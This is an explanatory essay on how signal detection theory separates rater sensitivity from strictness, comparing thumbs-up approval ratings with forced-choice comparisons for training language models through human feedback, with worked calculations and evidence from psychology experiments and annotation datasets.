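# What Single-Response Approval Ratings Lose Compared with Forced Choice Between Responses

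## Approval ratings, forced choices and signal detection theory

Companies that build language models mostly ask people to judge responses in one of two ways. In an approval rating, the rater sees one response and answers yes or no, usually with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In a forced choice, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Both procedures yield one binary label per judgement, but a thumbs-down can mean either that the response was poor or that the rater is hard to please, whereas in a forced choice even a rater who is hard to please has to pick one of the responses. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to study judgements under uncertainty, measures a judge's ability to tell good from bad separately from their readiness to say "good", so it can be used to calculate what each procedure loses.

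Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on training language models with human feedback, gives an example of two responses to a prompt asking for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B attributes the colour to light interacting "with the atmosphere and stuff".

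Suppose two raters see only response B, which is one sentence long, as the user asked, and contains nothing false. The lenient rater clicks thumbs-up. The stricter one, who expects an explanation to be informative, clicks thumbs-down. If they saw A and B side by side, both would almost certainly pick A. They may have had the same impression of B and differed only in how much they require before they approve.

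### Where the labels come from and where they go

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are used mainly in finished products. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a positive or negative mark on a single response as one of the most common kinds of feedback on models already in public use. Training usually relies on comparisons. In an early interface from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a worker conversed with the model and had to choose between two candidate responses. The worker could express the preference on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which the researchers then reduced to a binary signal. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, allows ties, so its votes are not strictly forced choices. Some companies collect both kinds of label at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company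 tests a new ChatGPT model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback alongside preferences in side-by-side comparisons.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that gives Lambert's book its title, the labels do not act on the language model directly. Developers first use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, a score. In the most common version, as Lambert sets it out, the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers response i to response j:

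P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the comparisons determine the difference between two responses' scores but not whether either response is good.

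The language model then writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developers update the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model can also learn from yes-or-no labels. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which train on responses marked correct or incorrect and output a probability of correctness. Developers can also add approval ratings as an extra signal, as OpenAI did with thumbs data for an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. So a quirk in the labels can end up in the language model's behaviour.

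### A noisy impression and a line across it

Signal detection theory began with radar engineers in the Second World War, who had to tell the echo of an aircraft from random electrical noise in their receivers. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) traces how the theory came to be applied to human judgement. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) applied it to people trying to spot a light against a uniformly lit background.

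Since the nineteenth century, psychologists had tried to measure thresholds, the faintest stimuli that a person can perceive. The National Academies' *Appendix B* explains that their estimates mixed up how well a person sensed the stimulus with how willing the person was to report one. Signal detection theory was useful to them because it separated the two. In the theory, a sensory process turns the stimulus into an internal impression, and a decision process turns that impression into "yes" or "no".

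Michael Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates the first half with a walk on a foggy night. The walker hears what sound like footsteps, sees a faint outline and perhaps smells a trace of perfume, then combines all of this into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that somebody is coming. On another night, with the same person at the same distance, the evidence would be a little stronger or weaker, because the fog and the walker's nerves vary.

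A rater who reads a response is in a similar position. The rater's evidence is a noisy overall impression of how good the response is. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, list sources of noise in judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable English, and these easily carry over to rating responses. People misread sentences, mistake ones that are hard to parse for ones that are wrong, and mark down well-formed sentences because the events they describe sound implausible.

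In the standard version of the theory, the evidence from many good responses forms a bell curve, and the evidence from bad responses forms another of the same width, centred lower. The two overlap because a bad response sometimes makes a good impression and a good response sometimes makes a poor one. The rater's sensitivity, d′ ("dee prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations of the noise. When d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the rater cannot tell good responses from bad.

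The evidence comes in degrees and the label does not, so the rater has to draw a line somewhere. That line is the criterion, c. The rater approves whatever lands above it and disapproves the rest. Psychologists use the name response bias for any tendency to favour one answer whatever the evidence ("response" there means the judge's answer, not a model's output), and in an approval rating the criterion is where that tendency sits. Two kinds of response and two possible labels make four outcomes:

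| | Rater approves | Rater disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Good response | Hit | Miss |
| Bad response | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of good responses that the rater approves, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of bad responses that the rater approves. Misses and correct rejections add no information, since their rates are 1 − H and 1 − F. H and F both rise if the rater relaxes the criterion, but H rises and F falls if the rater gets better at telling good responses from bad and keeps the criterion midway between the curves. Because these patterns differ, we can use H and F to separate the rater's criterion from the rater's ability to tell the responses apart.

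### From two rates to two quantities

The formulas use a function, Φ, and its inverse, z. Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The inverse takes a proportion and returns the corresponding x, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Put zero at the midpoint between the two curves. The good responses then centre on d′/2 and the bad ones on −d′/2. The rater approves a good response when its evidence exceeds c, and the part of the good curve above c has the area Φ(d′/2 − c). The same reasoning for the bad curve gives the false-alarm rate:

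H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Applying z to both sides turns these into z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other removes c, and adding them removes d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, zero means that the rater is unbiased, a positive value that the rater is strict, and a negative value that the rater is lenient. Landy instead measures the criterion from the centre of the lower curve. In one of the chapter's examples, with 47 hits out of 60 and 21 false alarms out of 60, c is 0.385. Measured from the midpoint, the same observer's c is −0.20. Because the sign can flip, anyone comparing criteria across papers has to check first where each paper puts zero.

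Huang and Ferreira give a small example whose numbers also apply to responses. A rater judges 25 good responses and 25 bad ones, approving 20 of the good and 10 of the bad, so H = 0.80 and F = 0.40. The z values are 0.842 and −0.253, which gives d′ = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095 and c = −½(0.842 − 0.253) = −0.29. This rater can tell good from bad moderately well and leans towards approval.

For a colleague with the same sensitivity and the opposite leaning, c = +0.29, the formulas give H = 0.60 and F = 0.20, so the colleague approves 15 of the good responses and 5 of the bad. The first rater gives 30 thumbs-up and the colleague gives 20 on the same fifty responses, but neither is the better judge, because each labels 35 of the 50 correctly.

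With only fifty judgements, the standard error of d′ in this example is about 0.38 and that of c about 0.19, by the usual large-sample approximation, so the rater's apparent leniency could still be due to chance. Small samples can also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite, so a rater who never approves a bad response would seem to have unlimited sensitivity. A common correction, from Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), is to add a half to the number of approvals and one to the number of responses before dividing. This lowers d′ in the example from 1.10 to 1.04.

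*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas and the same repair to language models that refuse requests. An unsafe request takes the place of the good response, and a refusal takes the place of the thumbs-up. Separating c from d′ matters there because a model that refuses more often may have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may just refuse more of everything.

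The equal-width assumption is questionable because responses can be bad in many more ways than they can be good, so one curve may well be wider than the other. Landy also treats this case, in which a d′ computed from a single pair of rates changes when the criterion moves. The equal-width model is still the natural place to start, since two rates can determine only two unknowns.

### What an approval rate leaves open

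A company that looks at its thumbs data usually has neither H nor F. It has the overall share of approvals. If p is the share of good responses among those that people rated, then

approval rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

This is one number that depends on three unknowns: p, d′ and c. The rater in the worked example approves 30 of 50 responses, or 60%. Here are four situations that all produce 60%, calculated from the formulas above:

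| Situation | Share of good responses | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater of the worked example | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| A rater who cannot tell good from bad | Any | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.25 |
| A much sharper, more lenient rater | 50% | 0.98 | 0.22 | 2.83 | −0.64 |
| An unbiased rater and a better model | 74% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.10 | 0 |

More ratings of the same kind would not help, because even a million thumbs would only establish the 60% very precisely, and all four rows would still fit it. A single label is even less informative. One thumbs-down on the vague sentence about the sky might come from a poor impression and an ordinary criterion, or from a decent impression and a high criterion, and we can't tell which from the label. The National Academies note that separating sensitivity from the criterion requires knowing how often the judge says yes when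 the signal is present and how often when it is absent. For approval ratings, this means that somebody must already have sorted the responses into good and bad.

The percentage of labels that are correct, the obvious summary, also mixes sensitivity with bias. Suppose again that d′ = 1.10 and that there are as many good responses as bad. An unbiased rater gets 71% of the labels right. A very lenient rater with the same sensitivity, at c = −1, approves 94% of the good responses and 67% of the bad ones, and so gets only 63% right. A developer who ranked the two by accuracy would drop the lenient rater for poor judgement, even though the raters differ only in their threshold for approval.

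### Two alternatives do not make a forced choice

In an approval rating, the rater judges a single response and must choose one of two labels. The established names for this kind of procedure are yes–no task, one-interval task and A–Not A task. In a two-alternative forced choice, the alternatives are the stimuli rather than the labels. The participant gets two stimuli together, knows that there is one of each kind, and says which is which. Researchers sometimes use this term for approval ratings too, perhaps because the rater must choose between two labels. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) identifies this usage as an error and cites as an example an earlier paper with Kopiez as first author.

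The names matter because the two tasks are open to different biases. In a yes–no task, a participant whose criterion is too low says "yes" too often. This can't happen in a two-alternative forced choice, because each choice accepts one stimulus and rejects the other, but participants can still favour whichever stimulus comes first, or second, which is called position bias. Psychologists therefore treat the percentage correct from a forced choice as a fair measure of sensitivity. Someone who mislabels approval ratings as forced choices may read their percentage correct the same way, and will then mistake the gap between the 71% and the 63% above for a difference in sensitivity.

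The comparisons that AI developers collect also differ somewhat from the textbook task. In the laboratory, each pair contains one signal and one blank by design, but two responses to a prompt may both be good or both be wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often just the better of the two, for instance the clearer or the "less incorrect" one. A rater can therefore choose correctly even when the chosen response is wrong.

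### Who decides that a response is good

In the classic hearing experiments, the experimenter knew whether a tone had been played and could therefore tell hits from false alarms. There is no such record of whether a language model's response is good, and this is the most awkward part of applying the theory to ratings. Every H and F above assumes a standard of "good" that does not depend on the rater under study. Huang and Ferreira take their standard from linguistics, counting a hit when a participant accepts a sentence that a linguistic theory predicts to be acceptable. If the theory is wrong, a participant's correct judgments can be scored as errors.

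The cleanest solution is to construct the responses so that the correct judgments are known in advance. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) does this with 210 short responses and a checklist of ten elements for each question. Because the construction determines which elements each response contains, the false-accept rate (the share of absent elements that the judge marks present) is well defined. Mathematical problems with known solutions come close to this standard, but most requests to chatbots do not.

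The usual fallback is consensus, which can be circular. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 ways of setting up a language model as a judge on 600 items. Where at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed, their majority verdict was treated as correct, and the researchers resolved the remaining 47 items by hand. The judges were unanimous on 429 items, so any error they all shared on those items would be counted as correct. This probably did little damage in this study, because every judge was given a verified answer and only had to check for a match. If the same procedure were used to judge the tone of a condolence letter, the "correct" verdicts would reflect little more than the judges' shared taste.

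A different weakness of expert panels is that they can only mark what they thought to look for. For *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), experts identified an error for each prompt, and an evaluator with a doctorate in clinical sciences then rejected a response only if it contained exactly that error. An approved response therefore lacks that one error but may well contain others.

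*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of language models that check responses for factual errors, shows how far an incomplete reference standard can distort a false-alarm rate. The reference label recorded only whether a response had adopted one particular false claim, so when a judge flagged a response that had avoided the claim, the flag automatically counted as a false positive. Human reviewers examined 25 of these flags. In 22 the judge had found a real error of another kind, in 2 the reference label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. None was confirmed as a false alarm, although with only 25 cases the true share could still be as high as about 12%. A false-alarm rate computed from the automatic labels would mainly have measured errors and omissions in the labels.

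Milder errors in sorting responses into good and bad also lower measured sensitivity. Suppose a tenth of the responses in each group of the worked example belonged in the other group. With no change in the rater, the expected hit rate would fall from 0.80 to 0.76 and the false-alarm rate would rise from 0.40 to 0.44. Measured sensitivity would drop from 1.10 to 0.86, a loss of more than a fifth.

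*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) treats a language model as the observer and examines whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, acts like a criterion. Temperature changes sensitivity as well, because the output being judged is the model's own and varies with the temperature. This complication does not arise with human raters, since their strictness does not alter the finished response they are rating.

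Many prompts, however, have no answer key, and people want different things from a response. One parent likes bedtime stories with a moral and another can't stand them. If the second parent gives a thumbs-down to a story with a moral that a panel has called good, the calculation records a miss. Enough such misses look like poor sensitivity or a strict criterion, even if this parent is perfectly consistent and approves freely of stories without morals. When a panel's judgments serve as the key, d′ measures agreement with the panel, which is narrower than the ability to tell good from bad. That agreement may be just what a company building for the typical user wants to know.

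Forced choice also needs a standard, because judging whether a choice is correct requires knowing which response is better. But the panel only has to rank the two responses, which it can do without agreeing on how good a response must be to count as good.

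## How a rater's criterion varies and what that does to approval ratings

To give an approval rating, a rater has to decide how good is good enough, and this criterion varies. All the raters may become stricter or more lenient together, for instance because they have got used to better models. The criterion may also vary randomly between raters or from moment to moment. Or it may depend on some feature of the response, as when a rater expects less of a friendly response than of a curt one. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of random variation, but not of the other two kinds.

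### A shift that all raters share

If a model gives good responses to 60% of prompts, raters like the one in the earlier worked example, with H = 0.80 and F = 0.40, approve 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 64% of its responses. If the same raters relax their criterion by 0.44 standard deviations of the noise in one judgement, their sensitivity stays at 1.10, but H rises to 0.90 and F to 0.57, so they approve 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.57 = 77% of the same responses.

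A developer who attributed those 13 points to a better model would badly overestimate its improvement. If H and F had stayed at 0.80 and 0.40, 92% of the model's responses would have had to be good for its approval rate to reach 77%.

Comparisons between models survive this kind of shift as long as the same raters judge both models under the same criterion. Going from 60% to 70% good responses adds 4 points of approval under the stricter criterion and about 3 under the laxer one, so the better model still comes out ahead. The trouble starts when the two rates come from different criteria. A model with 50% good responses gets 74% from the lenient raters, while a model with 70% good responses gets 68% from the stricter ones. A company that compares this year's thumbs with last year's, or one country's users with another's, could easily be in this position. (A criterion far from the midpoint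 also lowers the information in each label, which is a separate loss.)

The quality of what raters have been seeing can move everybody's criterion. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments in which something that participants were looking for became rarer or more common. In the experiment closest to an approval rating, 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics board and pressed "approve" or "reject" for 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them that it relieves itching, and record their reaction when it causes itching.

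For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the others, it fell in steps from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while the students in the stable group did not.

The effect was hard to suppress. In a simpler version, students decided whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. As the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50% to 6%, they began to call more of the in-between dots blue. This happened even when the researchers had told them that blue dots would become rarer, or had asked them to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. The request with the bonus shrank the estimated effect by about 30%, but the request alone didn't shrink it. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed.

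If raters of chatbots behave like this, approval rates will understate improvement. Suppose the model above improves from 60% to 80% good responses. Approval rises from 64% to 72% if the raters' criterion stays the same. But if they tighten it by a quarter of a standard deviation as bad responses become scarcer, approval stays at 64% despite the improvement.

The direction of the shift varies. People who search X-ray images of luggage miss more weapons when weapons are rare, which means they become more reluctant to report one. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference in direction to feedback. They showed coloured dots to 51 people and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, participants called more of the dots blue once blue was rare, as in the earlier experiments. When the computer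 told them after each dot whether they had been right, they called fewer of them blue. Sensitivity hardly changed in either condition.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more careful. A second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots, gave the same result when participants received feedback. Without feedback, the criterion loosened only for participants who had not just completed the feedback condition, so a habit from one block of judgements can carry over into the next.

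As a chatbot improves, bad responses become rarer. Ordinary users never learn whether a thumbs-down was "correct", so this evidence suggests that they would become stricter. Paid annotators whose employer checks their labels against a key might become more lenient. This extrapolates from judgments of dots and shapes, but it suggests that the two groups' approval rates could drift apart even if both see the same responses.

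### Random scatter makes raters look less sensitive

Random scatter has a different effect. Let x be the rater's evidence, whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, and let the criterion be c + e, where e is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, independent of x. Its standard deviation is σ, in units of the evidence noise. The rater approves when

x > c + e, which is the same as x − e > c

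So a rater with a wandering criterion gives the same labels as a rater with a fixed criterion and noisier evidence. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the noise in x − e has a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), and the rates become

H = Φ((d′/2 − c) / √(1 + σ²))

F = Φ((−d′/2 − c) / √(1 + σ²))

Taking z of both and subtracting removes c, as it did before:

pooled d′ = z(H) − z(F) = d′ / √(1 + σ²)

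When d′ = 1 and σ = 1, pooled sensitivity is 1/√2, or 0.71. The table gives other values, along with the share of correct labels when half of the responses are good and the average criterion is unbiased.

| σ | Pooled d′ when the true d′ is 1 | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 59% |

Small variation in a rater's criterion has little effect on approval ratings, because the effect depends on σ². It becomes serious only when the criterion varies about as much as the evidence itself.

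For example, two raters might both have d′ = 1, but one is strict (c = 1) and the other lenient (c = −1). The strict rater approves 31% of good responses and 7% of bad ones, and the lenient rater approves 93% and 69%. Pooling their labels gives approval rates of 62% for good responses and 38% for bad ones, which correspond to a d′ of 0.62. That is below the 0.71 in the table, although σ is again 1, because the formula assumes that criteria are normally distributed and these two both lie away from the mean.

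This happened in the dot experiments. Lyu and colleagues point out that without feedback, each participant was free to decide where blue begins, so the individual curves relating colour to the share of "blue" answers sat in different places. Averaging them produced a flatter curve, which made the participants look worse at telling the colours apart than they were. With feedback, the individual curves lined up and the average curve was steeper, but individual sensitivity was the same.

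If the company knows which rater gave which label, and each rater has judged enough responses of known quality, it can calculate d′ separately for each rater and recover the 1.0. It can't correct for scatter in a single rater's criterion this way, because no number of yes-or-no labels will separate e from the ordinary noise in x.

Differences between raters also limit how precisely a small team can measure a model's approval rate. With σ = 0.5, raters' personal approval rates for the 60%-good model described above would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The average from a team of five would therefore have a standard error of about 7 points, however many responses each rater judged. With 500 raters, the standard error would be 0.7 points.

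### How much people differ

Memory tests give the clearest measurements of how much people differ in strictness. In one series of experiments, students studied 48 words, then saw 96, half of them new, and said which ones they had studied. The average criterion was close to neutral, but among 41 students, values of c ranged from −1.01 to 1.10. The most lenient student claimed to remember 73% of the new words, and the strictest only 2%. A student's criterion on one test predicted their criterion on another ten minutes later, with a correlation of 0.67. Among 46 students who took the two tests a week apart, the correlation was 0.73.

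A range that wide in a group of 41 suggests that σ is around 0.5, which would lower pooled sensitivity by about a tenth. Measurement error accounts for some of the spread, so the true loss would be somewhat smaller.

Strictness carried over only partly to other tasks. When one test used words and the other used paintings, students' strictness on the two tests correlated at 0.64 or 0.45, depending on which came first. But strict students were no more likely than lenient ones to decline a quiz question when a wrong answer would cost them ten cents. A rater who is strict about code may therefore be lenient about poems.

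People also differ reliably in how far they shift their criterion. The experiments in *Who gives a criterion shift?* used instructions, payoffs and base rates to push participants towards one answer in memory and visual detection tests. How far each person shifted was stable over time and similar across the two kinds of test. So if a company tells its raters to be more critical, some will tighten their criterion a lot and others hardly at all, and the instruction may make their criteria vary more as well as moving the average.

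Studies of judgements that resemble approval ratings provide some evidence of both kinds of scatter. In the ethics-board experiment, Levari and colleagues' statistical model fitted the data significantly better when they let each student start with a different threshold, and better again when they let each student drift at a different rate. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe the same instability in people who taste food samples one at a time. A taster may detect a slight rancidity and still put the sample in the wrong category, because the taster's line between the categories has moved since the last sample.

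### Essay graders

Testing organisations have long dealt with strict and lenient graders. *Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring* (DeCarlo, 2008) applied signal detection theory to written answers from tests run by ETS, the American organisation behind the TOEFL and the GRE. In this kind of model, every answer has a true score that nobody observes, and each grader gets a noisy impression of it. Each grader has a sensitivity and a series of criteria, one for each step up the scoring scale. Because several graders score the same answers, the model can estimate these quantities without an answer key.

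Later versions of the model extend it. *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring* (DeCarlo, 2010) uses the grader model as the first level of a hierarchical model. *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020) drops the assumption that a grader tells all the score levels apart equally well. This change matters for rating responses too, since it is probably easier to tell a terrible response from a mediocre one than a good one from an excellent one.

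DeCarlo also studied how the graders' parameters relate to agreement between them, which annotation projects often use as a sign of quality. Under the formulas for yes-or-no labels, raters can agree more often without being any better at telling good responses from bad. If half the responses are good and the raters' errors are independent, two unbiased raters with d′ = 1.10 will give the same label 59% of the time. Two very lenient raters with the same sensitivity (c = −1) will agree 72% of the time, because both approve most of what they see.

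Professional graders with a shared rubric seem to differ much less in severity than students in a memory experiment differ in their criteria. In a simulation for a 2019 statistics conference, Lange had five graders score essay answers from 10,000 students. The graders' severities came from a bell curve with a spread parameter of 0.25, which Lange chose to agree with values from real large-scale grading. The students' abilities had a spread parameter of 1.1. It is unclear whether 0.25 is a standard deviation or a variance, but the conclusion is much the same. The random noise in models of this type has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so σ would be either 0.14 or 0.28, and pooling would lower d′ by at most 4%.

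The simulation also illustrates that measuring severity requires some work to be graded by more than one rater. Half of the students had two graders, and the severity estimates depended only on those students. Thumbs data from a chatbot have no such overlap because users rate the responses in their own conversations, so there is no second rating to show whether a user who often clicks thumbs-down is just strict.

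Graders also change over time. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) work with samples of answers from an earlier occasion that graders score again. Because the answers are the same, a shift in the scores means the graders have changed. The sample can contain equal numbers of answers at each original score, match the original distribution of scores, or combine the two approaches, and the statistical test must account for this choice.

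### Annotators of language-model output

Annotators who judge chatbots often work with vaguer instructions than essay graders, and some recent measurements suggest that they are less consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Because PluriHarms participants rated prompts rather than responses, their scores are evidence about annotators' strictness in general and only indirectly about approval ratings.

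PRISM includes cases in which one annotator scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. Another gave an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching an 89 and a 15. If they had been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, either person could have given the same response different ratings at different times.

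The researchers found 44 repeated pairs of this kind with scores at least 15 points apart. Because they picked the pairs for being far apart, these cases show that big swings happen, but not how often. The researchers also found that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs, but this figure is not a clean measure of self-consistency. In a sample of 136 conflicting pairs that they examined more closely, only 65 had matching responses. In the rest, the annotator may have had a good reason to give different scores.

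Removing the inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms appears to flip the majority harm label for about 11% of its 150 prompts, not the 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues report. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt, split the scores at 50 into harmful and not harmful, and took the majority. They then compared majorities drawn from all annotators with majorities drawn from only the more consistent half, and with majorities drawn from only the less consistent half. The label changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine both counts (28 of 150), but only the 17 changes result from removing the inconsistent annotators.

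That is still a lot of changed labels, and random scatter alone would not explain their direction. The more consistent half scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average, and across annotators the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Because the halves are about equal in size, dropping the inconsistent one raises the overall average by about 6.5 points. A developer who removes noisy annotators to reduce scatter therefore also shifts the average criterion and unintentionally makes the dataset stricter.

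Some of this link may come from how the researchers measured inconsistency. They compared how much an annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much random selections of the same annotator's scores varied. But the prompts within a theme are not equally harmful, so an annotator who carefully separates mild self-harm prompts from severe ones counts as less consistent than one who gives them all 100. Strict annotators could look consistent partly because their scores have reached the top of the scale.

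Screening annotators by background probably wouldn't make their ratings more consistent. Among 97 annotators, age, education, politics and a range of psychological measures predicted almost nothing about how inconsistent they were. The theme of the prompts accounted for more than four times as much of the variance as the identity of the annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

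### A criterion that follows a feature of the response

Suppose that raters lower their criterion by an amount k whenever a response is friendly. They approve a friendly response when

x > c − k, which is the same as x + k > c

If a rater lowers the criterion by k for friendly responses, the labels are exactly the same as if those responses were better by k. This is worse than random variation in the criterion, which only weakens the relation between labels and quality. A lower criterion for friendly responses makes the rater approve them more often than equally good responses that are less friendly.

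With k = 0.44, the numbers from the beginning of this section apply again. A plain model and a friendly model that each give 60% good responses will get approval rates of 64% and 77%. The friendly model would still get 64% approval if only 20% of its responses were good. Hiring ten thousand raters who share the tendency would only make the estimate of the 13-point gap more precise, and a reward model trained on their labels could learn to score friendliness. Forced choice does not necessarily fix this, since a rater may give the friendlier of two responses the same advantage.

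This differs from scatter, which cancels out with enough annotators. The PluriHarms data include an example of scatter in one of three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent requests in different words. Both prompts asked how to take an app apart to find its security weaknesses. Although 22% of annotators rated the two wordings more than 30 points apart, they disagreed about which to rate higher, and the averages were 48 and 49.

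The second pair of prompts asked for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. A similar share of annotators, 24%, changed their ratings by more than 30 points between the two wordings, but here the averages were 80 and 65. The wording pulled the group in one direction, so a larger group would have shown the same gap. The gap may not be an error, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the higher-scoring version mentioned "ignoring alarms", which some people may reasonably find worse.

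In the third pair, about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, both averages were 6 and only 5% of annotators moved by more than 30 points. Almost everyone could see that these prompts were harmless. Similarly, Huang and Ferreira note that strict and lenient judges disagree about doubtful sentences, but presumably nobody accepts a random string of words. So the criterion matters most for responses of middling quality and has less effect on approval rates close to 0% or 100%.

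The type of material can also shift the criterion. In the memory experiments, 31 students took a test on paintings and then one on words. They demanded much more evidence before calling a painting familiar than a word, although they were equally good at both tests. Another 35 students took the tests in the opposite order, and their average criterion was about the same for both, so the shift depends on the order of the tests as well as on the material. If raters of chatbots are stricter about some kinds of task than others, a model used mostly for the tasks they judge leniently will look better than it is.

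### When a moving criterion is not a mistake

So far, this section has treated every shift in a rater's criterion as an error. One objection is that a thumbs-down means the user was dissatisfied, and users are entitled to become harder to satisfy. Someone who has used a better chatbot for six months has good reason to expect more from the next one. A nurse checking a dose should be stricter than a student settling a bet, and the same person may need an exact answer in the morning and a rough one in the evening. On this view, the criterion is part of what a company should measure, and a procedure that removed it would discard information about what users need.

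Levari and colleagues write that a shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime declines. Raters of chatbot responses make both kinds of judgement. They can reasonably judge whether a joke is funny enough by comparing it with the other jokes on offer, but the safety of a stated drug dose doesn't depend on how bad the previous five responses were.

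Even a stable personal bias can be reasonable. In three two-choice tasks with 443, 443 and 498 participants, people's biases were in the optimal direction given how variable their own evidence was for each category. A rater who has often been fooled by fluent but wrong responses may be right to be strict.

If a company wants to know how many of its users were content with what they got, the approval rate should fall when users become stricter, because fewer of them are content. But the label doesn't record what the user needed, so when approval falls from 77% to 64%, the model may have got worse or users may have started to expect more. The company should look for the fault if the model got worse, but it may have nothing to repair if expectations rose.

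Not all shifts come from needs, either. The students who judged dots had no reason to want more blue ones, and their judgments kept shifting even when they could have earned money by being consistent. It is also hard to think of a need that would make the same greeting worth 10 points one day and 100 on another. Other cases are less clear. One PRISM annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator has in mind, and both scores may have been sincere. A company could find out how much of a change in approval comes from its users by showing today's users some of last year's responses, much as testing organisations do with old essays.

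## How forced choice removes the criterion, and the biases that remain

In a forced choice, the rater doesn't have to decide how good is good enough. According to the difference model, the standard account of the task, the rater forms a noisy impression of each response, subtracts the second from the first, and picks the first if the result is positive and the second if it is negative. The subtraction cancels out the rater's strictness but not some other biases. Experiments have also cast doubt on parts of the model.

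### One subtraction

Suppose that one response is good and the other is bad. As before, the evidence from the good response, G, centres on d′/2 and the evidence from the bad one, B, on −d′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The difference G − B therefore centres on d′, and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances add up. The rater chooses correctly whenever G − B is above zero, so

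P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

At d′ = 1, a rater picks the better response in Φ(0.707), or 76.0%, of forced choices. In approval ratings, a rater with the same sensitivity labels at most Φ(d′/2), or 69.1%, of responses correctly when half of them are good, and only an unbiased rater reaches that maximum.

| d′ | Approval rating, unbiased rater | Approval rating, very strict or very lenient rater (c = ±1) | Forced choice, any rater |
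|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 56% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 74% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 84% | 98% |

A rater making a forced choice reads two responses instead of one, so these figures do not establish which procedure makes better use of a rater's time.

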